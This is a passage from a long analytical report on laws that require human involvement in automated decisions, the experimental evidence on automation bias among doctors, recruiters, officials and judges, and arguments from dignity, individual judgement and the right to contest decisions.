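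EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the law for its exemptions and for not letting individuals sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually have 60 days to correct a violation first. A lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law.

The act handles blame better. In discrimination cases, courts must divide liability between the software's developer and the company that used it according to each one's share of the fault, and most contract clauses that shift this liability to the other party are void. These rules make it harder for one company to pass all the blame to another, though they do not protect an individual clerk from an angry manager.

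### More human involvement where more is at stake

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. A department first completes an assessment that assigns the system one of four impact levels, which range from brief and reversible effects at level I to permanent and irreversible effects at level IV. Software can decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

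This approach addresses one cause of nominal approval, since staff who don't have to decide thousands of small matters can spend more time on the serious ones. It also applies a reversibility test, like UNESCO's, before the system is in use.

A system's level depends largely on the department's own answers, however. Under the published scoring method, a score above 50 percent puts a system at level III, and a department with strong precautions gets a 15 percent reduction. A system with a raw score of 55 percent can therefore drop to level II, where a person does not have to make the final decision. The reduction may be fair if the precautions reduce the risk, but they may consist largely of documentation and consultation, which do not help someone whose case the software has misjudged.

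The directive requires staff training but does not measure whether the person at level III departs from the software's output. The Treasury Board, which manages government administration, enforces the directive internally and cannot impose fines. National security systems are exempt. Someone affected by a decision can ask a court to review it under ordinary administrative law.

### Decisions that only a person may take

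The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. It covers self-employed people as well as employees. Uber could therefore no longer defend closing an account just by offering a review afterwards, but it may still let software allocate rides.

The directive covers systems that "take or support" significant decisions, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by adding a person to the process. Platforms must assign enough people to oversee these systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and may not punish overseers for doing so. This protection addresses the fear of punishment that kept staff at Polish job centres from correcting their profiling system. Workers can also demand an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to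 answer.

But the clause on closures requires only that "a human being" take the decision, and it sets no minimum time or required evidence. A court would have to decide whether two employees in Kraków who confirm a fraud warning have taken the decision or merely passed on the system's. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A courier in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform.

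American health insurance laws have stricter rules about who decides. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve care by itself, so insurers can reserve clinicians' time for the decisions that can hurt patients.

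Other states have passed variations on this rule. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse determinations, even in part. Nebraska only forbids AI from being the "sole basis" of a denial. This wording is close to that of the French law of 1978 and has the same weakness.

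| Rule | Trigger | What the human must be able to do | Enforcement | Main exemptions or ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request | Data protection regulator | Meaningful involvement in every decision |
| Brazil | Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Nothing, since software may do the review | Data protection authority | Human involvement |
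| Quebec | Exclusively automated decision | Hear the person and be in a position to review | Commission d'accès à l'information | Human involvement |
| South Korea | Fully automated decision with significant effects | Decide again after a valid refusal | Personal Information Protection Commission | Human involvement; no right to refuse under consent, contract or law |
| China | Solely automated decision with a major effect | Not specified | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities; courts | Human involvement |
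| Convention 108+ | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Not specified, but someone or something must consider the person's views | National authorities, once in force | A law with safeguards |
| California privacy rules | Significant decision without qualifying human involvement | Overturn the decision, if the business offers an appeal | Privacy agency and attorney general | Qualifying involvement; smaller businesses; some hiring tools |
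| Colorado | Software materially influences a decision with an adverse outcome | Weigh evidence and change the decision without defaulting to the output | Attorney general only | Commercially unreasonable reviews; fraud prevention; many insurers and health bodies |
| Canada | Federal department uses software for an administrative decision | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | Treasury Board | Lower impact levels; national security |
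| Platform Work Directive | Platform uses automated monitoring or decision systems | Decide on account closures; override the system | Data protection authorities | Platforms mainly for renting out assets or reselling goods |
| California SB 1120 | Insurer uses software in reviewing medical necessity | Judge the clinical issues and the patient's circumstances | State health plan and insurance regulators | Approvals; denials on other grounds |

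### "A human" or "a doctor"

A licence is a less vague standard than "meaningful involvement" and much easier to check. An inspector can look up whether the person who refused to approve a knee operation is a physician and works in a relevant field. A physician is also better able than a clerk to resist a mistaken recommendation, because they can recognise a patient who does not fit the software's general pattern.

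But a licensed doctor may not understand the software or have time to use their medical knowledge. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting misleading and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A law that required only a doctor's approval would have allowed such quick denials. SB 1120 is stronger because it also specifies what the doctor must consider, which would take longer than 1.2 seconds.

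A professional licence also changes who takes the blame. A medical board can discipline a doctor who signs a denial without reviewing the case, which gives the doctor a reason to object when an employer sets an impossible quota. If the objection fails, the licence may make matters worse, because the insurer controls the workload and the software while the doctor signs the denial and risks their career. The Platform Work Directive handles this better by forbidding platforms to punish people who override their systems. Ideally, a law would require reviewers to be qualified and also protect them from punishment for overriding the system.

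A sector law may also cover only some of the automated decisions in its sector. SB 1120 reserves only questions of medical necessity for professionals, so an insurer can still let software refuse a claim because a form is incomplete or the policy excludes the treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, found that insurers on the federal marketplace gave medical necessity as the reason for only about 6 percent of their in-network denials in 2023. The figure excludes California, which runs its own marketplace, but it suggests that SB 1120 may apply to only a small share of denials. State insurance laws also generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

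Many other decisions, such as refusing a loan or closing a courier's account, have no suitable profession for a law to name and no public register of people competent to make them. Colorado's August draft would instead require the reviewer to have a level of subject knowledge that matches the decision and the harm it can do. This standard is flexible enough for both banks and landlords, but the company chooses the reviewer and judges whether they know enough. Marta would probably benefit more from a law that required the reviewer to read her explanation and respond to it in writing, whatever the reviewer's job title.

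## What experiments and records show about human reviewers

Lawmakers who require a human reviewer usually expect that person to notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this expectation mostly with doctors, but also with recruiters, lenders, officials and judges. A reviewer can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, so the most informative studies compare the performance of people alone, people using the software, and the software alone.

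### Recruiters and lenders

One of the largest experiments with professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports tests in the summer of 2023 on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent doing a job, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back, to represent repaying a loan.

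The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with grades from one of the versions. They earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well. The researchers told those who received grades which version had produced them, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

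Neither version influenced the professionals much. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the software every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias.

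The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without software, the professionals favoured women. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the generic version they favoured men and put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. So reviewers can disregard most of what a discriminatory system recommends and still pass on some of its discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest that professionals overrode the fair software to favour the applicants they preferred. Their analysis supports this only in part, because personal preferences affected choices about equally with either version of the software and without any. The task was also a simplified version of real hiring, in which the professionals compared two short tables, could not read a CV or talk to anybody, and had a few euros at stake.

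*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a résumé-screening experiment, found far more deference. Its 528 participants received simulated AI advice that favoured candidates of one race, for 16 occupations, and chose those candidates up to 90 percent of the time. The bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The European professionals had written down their own preferences before they saw any advice, which may have made them less willing to follow it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

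Better software can also make human reviewers perform worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI than with higher-quality AI. With the higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced colleagues, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

### Doctors who see a wrong answer

In an experiment led from Peking University Third Hospital, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 knee scans to judge whether a ligament had torn. They read each scan twice, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. With AI they made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these, or 45.5 percent, the AI was wrong and the same clinician had read the scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

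The AI prevented many more mistakes than it caused, since the clinicians made about 1,020 without it. The percentage looks large partly because so few other mistakes remained. Some of the 132 may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between a clinician's two readings. When the AI and the unaided reading were both wrong, the assisted reading was right more than a third of the time, and the AI's wrong answer can hardly have helped.

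More worrying for regulators, the usual precautions did not prevent the problem. The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses, displayed the AI's confidence beside each diagnosis, and told them not to rely on it when confidence was low. Yet the AI misled them most often when its confidence was low. Clinicians without training in sports medicine were much more open to its influence, good and bad, than the specialists.

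A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), used a language model that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. The table's figures for the AI's own accuracy in both studies, and the last two figures for the knee scans, follow from the published counts.

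| | Knee scans | Skin disease questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 40 clinicians | 46 physicians |
| Correct without AI | 87.2% | 70.8% |
| Correct with AI | 96.4% | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Took correct advice when their own answer was wrong | 97% | 64% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong | 76% | 65% |

With AI help, the clinicians reading knee scans did better than either they or the AI did alone, which is the result lawmakers hope for. The physicians also improved with AI help, but they would have scored higher by copying the model's answer every time.

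When the model was wrong, the physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the physicians decided for themselves what counted as support, so some may have read a source generously because the model's answer already seemed plausible. Even so, the finding is evidence against the view that citations make review safe.

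Training has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group with correct advice. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

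Physicians in the trial had all taken a course that taught them to look for errors in the AI's advice, yet they still missed enough errors to lower their scores. Because everyone took the course, the trial cannot show that it was useless. It also cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none, since no group worked without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists received advice that they believed came from a new AI product. The advice was correct for the first ten scans, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. A hospital would probably not keep using a product this unreliable for long, so the experiment is better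 evidence of how people respond to a wrong suggestion than of how often they would meet one.

Other experiments found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and AI advice moved their estimates across an important threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those changes, 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, and 29 did the reverse.

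*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials in which physicians used language models or other AI. In one from 2026, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone. In another, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not fully prevent this. Most of the language models in these trials are well behind current ones, so their error rates are out of date, but the way doctors react to confident wrong answers has probably changed less.

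### Confidence is a poor guide

After the knee study, the researchers interviewed 20 of the participating clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. One said the AI's mistakes were obvious.

People who check the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, show the same misplaced confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

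An organisation therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they exercised independent judgement, because a clerk may sincerely sign a statement saying so and still be mistaken.

### Officials, risk scores and the 2024 meta-analysis

Findings on public officials are less consistent than those from the medical studies. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

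The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find that officials follow algorithms selectively, although other researchers often cite these experiments as evidence that they do. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which would mean that selective deference is not a fixed habit.

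In a 2019 experiment on criminal risk scores, Ben Green and Yiling Chen had people predict defendants' behaviour with or without an algorithm's advice. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, people with the advice predicted better than those without it but significantly worse than the algorithm. The advice also affected predictions about Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high. In other laboratory studies, participants hardly reacted to advice, and in one they changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases.

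A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. As Wilson and colleagues report in their paper on humanwashing, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, while tasks such as writing showed gains. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. Medical Economics cites a similar finding from a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies.

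The meta-analysis also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it, so Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The physicians who answered the skin questions fit both findings, since with AI they scored lower than the model but well above their own unaided score.

The law partly determines which comparison matters. A British bank may use software alone or add a clerk, so it should ask whether the clerk improves on the software. An EU bank without a valid exception to Article 22 must involve a clerk, so it should ask whether the software helps the clerk.

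### What the records add

Laboratory participants know that someone is watching them, and few handle a real caseload. Administrative records avoid both problems but rarely show whether the reviewer's decision was right.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, describes how staff entered each person's details and answers from a computer-based interview, and the software gave the person a score from 0 to 8. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2 percent of people were assigned to the first profile, 65 percent to the second and 33 percent to the third.

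Polish staff changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, although nobody could expect a questionnaire to capture the circumstances of 99 percent of a country's unemployed. HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category, and staff also had reason to fear questions from the ministry. The Polish record is therefore better evidence of nominal approval than of automation bias, because staff may well have disagreed with the software and kept quiet.

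American judges have behaved quite differently. In one study reviewed in *Man and machine*, they followed a widely used pretrial risk score 70 percent of the time, and several other studies found frequent overrides. When Kentucky introduced a risk tool, judges first adjusted to its recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A trial lasting a few weeks would have shown only the initial change.

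Frequent overrides do not prove good judgement. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's score in sentencing, and that Black defendants received longer sentences. But another study in the same review found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. A general rule on human oversight allows good judges to correct the score, but it also allows others to act on their prejudices.

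People can also miss serious errors when they review cases without software. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had approved a judgment without the debtor's taking part. They found that 4 percent had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10 percent of the cases the judgment was for too much money, and 32 percent contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before the judgment was approved. The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, and an average file has about 55 pages. The 4 percent figure is a rough estimate because it represents only seven or eight cases, but the court receives as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments a year.

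Evidence about the effect of time limits comes from American patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that they then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because these examiners are experienced and have just earned a promotion.

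### Soldiers and civilian reviewers

Military and civilian reviewers share some of these difficulties. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who combined studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They explained over-reliance as a problem of attention. People with several things to do stop checking whatever usually works, and do so more often as their workload grows. This could apply to an air-defence crew or a benefits office.

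Knowledge of AI also matters in both fields. In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A 20-hour course might leave physicians in the middle group, but nobody has tested that. Horowitz and Kahn studied the general public, and soldiers with years of training on one system might behave differently.

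Time pressure differs more between military and civilian settings. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, and no manager could have given it longer because a missile seemed to be on its way. In Los Angeles, the four minutes result from the court's budget. In most civilian offices, somebody chose the pace and could change it. Slowing down may reduce the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, AI advice led participants to wrongly overturn about 7 percent of judgements with or without time pressure, but the errors were larger under pressure.

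Civilian reviewers have a large potential advantage over military ones because they can also learn from the people they decide about. But defendants respond in only about 6 percent of the debt cases filed in Los Angeles, so the court has to find nearly all the errors itself. Complaints also miss errors in the person's favor, because people don't appeal when they receive a loan they should have been refused.

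Armed forces publish very little about how often their reviewers disagree with software, so error rates cannot be compared directly. The civilian evidence also has gaps. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, describes the existing evidence as mixed and mostly from laboratory or observational studies. It explains that better tests are rare because the most direct one would deliberately show officials worse scores for some real applicants, which would be unethical.

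### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022 Green, who had run the risk-score experiment with Chen, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they rested on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can provide this oversight. He thought the evidence, including findings like these, showed that people mostly can't, and concluded that the policies do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

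In this argument, an agency wants to use software that might treat people unfairly, and critics object. The agency promises that an official will check every result, which removes the critics' best objection. If the official then fails to catch the errors, the public is left with the same bad software and false reassurance, and the agency and its supplier can blame the official. Without the promise, the agency might have had to improve the software or give it up.

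Green therefore proposed to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put a similar burden on Uber, but only after the drivers had lost their accounts.

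The proposal's main strength is its timing, and a pilot before adoption would not be very hard to run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits office takes 1,000 old cases in which it knows the right result. Caseworkers alone get 120 wrong, the software alone gets 90 wrong, and caseworkers with the software get 100 wrong. The office could truthfully say that the software helps its staff, even though the two together make ten more mistakes than the software alone.

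Even then, comparing total errors might mislead. If the software alone wrongly suspends payments to 60 people and misses 30 overpayments, while caseworkers using the software wrongly suspend payments to 30 people and miss 70 overpayments, the caseworkers make 10 more mistakes but leave half as many people without money they are owed. Somebody has to decide which mistakes matter more, and Green's public review is a sensible place to do it.

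The proposal also has weaknesses. A pilot can make an agency's human review look better than it will be in regular use, since staff are fresh and know they are being tested. The Kentucky judges quickly returned to their old habits, so an agency would have to repeat the test regularly. Public approval could become as much of a formality as an official's signature. Green was also writing about governments, and it's hard to see who would vote on a bank's scoring software, although a regulator could demand the same evidence.

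His reading of the evidence is also more pessimistic than the newer studies justify. The clinicians reading knee scans corrected most of the AI errors they could have caught, and they were more accurate than the AI. Requiring proof before any use of software does harm where existing review is bad. A Los Angeles court that waited for perfect oversight would go on approving defective judgments by hand, so the software should be compared with what the court does now.

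### When reviewers improve the result

Reviewers help most when they know something that the software doesn't. The meta-analysis found gains where people were better judges than the software. When Marta, the plumber, missed two loan payments, a clerk who read her hospital letter would be a better judge of them than a program that only counted them. The professionals in the European experiment believed that they contributed by assessing an individual's situation. But the experiment gave them no individual situations to assess, so it tested them on the part of the work where they had least to offer.

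It also helps if reviewers form an opinion before they see the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more when the AI's recommendation came first. This is only a partial remedy, since the physicians who answered questions about skin disease committed to an answer before seeing the model's and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the model was wrong.

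Giving reviewers evidence they can check quickly seems to make a larger difference. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks debt cases against a list of legal requirements and highlights the relevant passages in the court file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 26 percent faster. On requirements that involved long searches, errors fell by up to 62 percent. The students had more time than court staff do, so the benefit in a busy courthouse could be larger or smaller.

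Citations helped the law students and sometimes misled the physicians, probably because only the law students' citations could settle the question. A highlighted date in a court file shows when a debtor last paid, but a passage in a dermatology textbook may be accurate and relevant without showing that this patient has the disease. When a bank refuses a loan, it could link the software's claim about a missed payment to the account record, but no link can prove that the customer will miss another payment.

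Software can also withhold its advice when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers calculated what would have happened if the AI had withheld its diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans, where it tended to do more harm than good. The mistakes they attributed to automation bias would have fallen from 132 to 77. Although 27 corrections would have been lost, total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265. They did not test this in a new trial, and they chose the 16 scans using the same data, so the real gain may be smaller. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also found that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint result. The approach would suit a lender, whose software could send Marta's file to a clerk without a recommendation because few past customers resemble her.

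Correcting the software should take no more effort than accepting its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. The Polish system was an extreme case of this problem. Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they seldom found out, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, along with guidance on when to override the software.

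All of this requires enough time, and hiring more reviewers may not provide it for long. Naito treats the burden on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If that burden grows by 30 percent a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years, so doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by only that long. The model is theoretical, and it fits places where anyone can submit as much as they like. A hospital's caseload does not grow at that rate, but job applications might, now that applicants can have AI write hundreds of them. An employer could limit how many applications each person may send, which would protect reviewers' time but also shut out some people who need many attempts to find work.

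## Whether a human decider secures dignity, a hearing and responsibility

Experiments can show whether reviewers catch errors, but people also want human deciders for reasons unrelated to error. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the accuracy argument for human deciders to weaken as software improves. Some writers argue that a machine's decision offends human dignity, or that everyone deserves to be heard and to be judged as an individual. Others argue that somebody must answer for the result.

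### Dignity

Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the best-known argument from dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons would obey the laws of war and save lives on average. He thought it might still be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, in which case no technical improvement could justify it.

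Heyns argued that a person who decides to kill has to live with each death, which a machine cannot do because it has no morality and cannot die. He also worried that mercy would be lost. Soldiers can be cruel, but some behave better than the law requires, and a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do more.

One difficulty is that people also make an autonomous weapon's choices, but earlier. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) ask how a soldier's decision to shoot a lawful target differs morally from the decision to program and deploy such a weapon. The question is harder to answer if the soldier only fires at coordinates from a distant command centre.

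Shany and Shereshevsky's own answer is that the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but do not oblige them to. They cite George Orwell, who declined to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Programmers could design a weapon to spare half-dressed men, but that would just be another rule, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky value the freedom to hold fire for reasons nobody foresaw.

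This argument is stronger than the one from compassion because it does not assume that soldiers are usually kind. It gives less protection against software that only recommends targets. Shany and Shereshevsky consider such software importantly different from autonomous weapons because a person can still refuse. But an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender, the Israeli targeting database, never sees the person being targeted.

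Heyns applied the principle to "other grave consequences" as well as killing, and gave court judgments as an example. The freedom to hold fire has civilian equivalents. A benefits official may be able to waive a debt, and a prosecutor can drop a case. If software makes these decisions, people lose the chance that somebody will let them off. A clerk who calculates pensions has no such freedom, and probably shouldn't have it. Leniency is much harder to call mercy in hiring, because leniency towards one applicant takes the job from another.

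A separate civilian argument is that judging people by a profile alone treats them as objects, a worry rooted in French and German law. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of this argument. In the strong form, human involvement by itself makes a decision more humane. In the weak form, the human matters because they can consider individual circumstances or let people put their case. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the strong view "neo-Luddite".

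The weak form is more convincing. When Marta, the plumber, applies for her van loan, a clerk who glances at her score and signs the refusal shows her no more respect than she would get from an automated refusal. People may also care less about who decides than the strong form implies. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw decisions as less legitimate as AI played a larger part, but it mattered far more to them whether somebody had collected the data for that decision or a third party had compiled it.

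Pretending that a person decided may be worse than admitting that software did. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be:

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be involved | "Manifest humanity": a doctor uses a scan to make a diagnosis | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk signs whatever the software decides |
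| No human appears to be involved | "Faux automation": a remote driver steers a robot that seems to steer itself | "Full automation": a lottery draws the winners |

They argue that a mismatch between how a decision appears to be made and how it is actually made can injure people's dignity and deprive them of a meaningful chance to contest it. If Marta thinks the clerk weighed her case, she may write to the clerk about her hospital stay instead of challenging the score. A notice that software had refused her would be more useful. Nominal human approval can therefore damage the dignity that a human-decision requirement is supposed to protect.

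### Judgement of the individual

Software trained on past cases treats Marta as a member of a group, such as borrowers who missed two payments. If its developers add data on hospital stays, it places her in a smaller group. She may object that other borrowers' behavior has nothing to do with her.

Reuben Binns uses the term individual justice to mean that a decision-maker assesses each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), he argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. He had discussed a similar idea, that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019).

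Loan officers also generalise, sometimes from very little data, as when an officer distrusts plumbers because two of them defaulted last year. But a person can notice a fact that no earlier case contained and work out why it matters, which is what software that predicts from past cases does worst. Newer systems can read Marta's letter and discuss the hospital stay, so the practical gap is narrowing, whatever one thinks of the principle.

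Binns acknowledges that individual judgement can conflict with consistency. If one clerk accepts the hospital stay as an excuse and another doesn't, two borrowers with the same history get different answers. Access to human judgement can also be unequal. If a bank refuses everyone who scores below 40, accepts everyone above 60 and gives the rest to clerks, nobody reads Marta's letter, because she scored 38. Yet she needs individual judgement more than somebody with an ordinary history and a score of 50.

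Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judges on grounds of equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. By this standard, robots should not serve as jurors until they can also be defendants. A human juror can think that they might have been the defendant, which affects how they approach the task even if it does not improve the verdict.

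Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later add, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that this exchange of roles makes mercy possible and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies, in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If role-reversibility is meant to prevent contempt for defendants, for instance, a court could look for other ways to do so.

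The role-reversibility argument applies best to juries, since almost any juror could stand trial one day. It works fairly well for a loan officer, who probably has a mortgage, and less well for a welfare official who will never need welfare. In war, two soldiers who face each other could swap places, but a drone operator thousands of kilometres away runs almost no risk from the person on the screen. The argument would therefore count against remotely piloted weapons too, even though a person controls them.

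### Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq, writing about government decisions, thinks that none of these concerns justifies a general right to a human decision. Huq examines four possible grounds for such a right: overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to give reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to society. Huq concludes that each supports human involvement in some cases at most, and would usually prefer that people have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that they can enforce in court.

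In one of Huq's examples, people did worse than the software they replaced, and in another, a person caught an automated system's mistake. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using software that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer. An automated background check wrongly flagged a woman in Arkansas named Catherine Taylor, who was refused housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Flint is weak evidence against giving people a hearing, because the software there assessed pipes rather than people who could give their side.

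A risk score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. If software gives 100 loan applicants a 40 percent risk of default, about 40 of them should default if they get loans. Calibration is a valuable protection because a court can use records to test it and detect software that overstates the risk for one ethnic group. But if the bank refuses all 100 applicants, including a woman named Marta, about 60 people who would have repaid get no loan, even though the software is perfectly calibrated. A court can use calibration to check that the software treats the group correctly, but not to decide whether Marta is one of the 60, which is what she wants to show.

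Huq also argues that the difference between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people design and train the software. On this view, a demand for a human decision is about when a person gets involved. That changes the practical question from whether Marta needs a person at the start to whether she needs one later.

### The chance to answer back

For most civilian decisions, a good right to contest the outcome probably protects people better than having a human make the first decision. The person affected often knows something that is missing from the file, and a clerk working only from the file cannot learn it. An objection also gives the reviewer a specific question to answer, which is easier than looking for an unknown mistake among thousands of cases. Objections can correct human errors as well as machine errors, if the law allows them against both.

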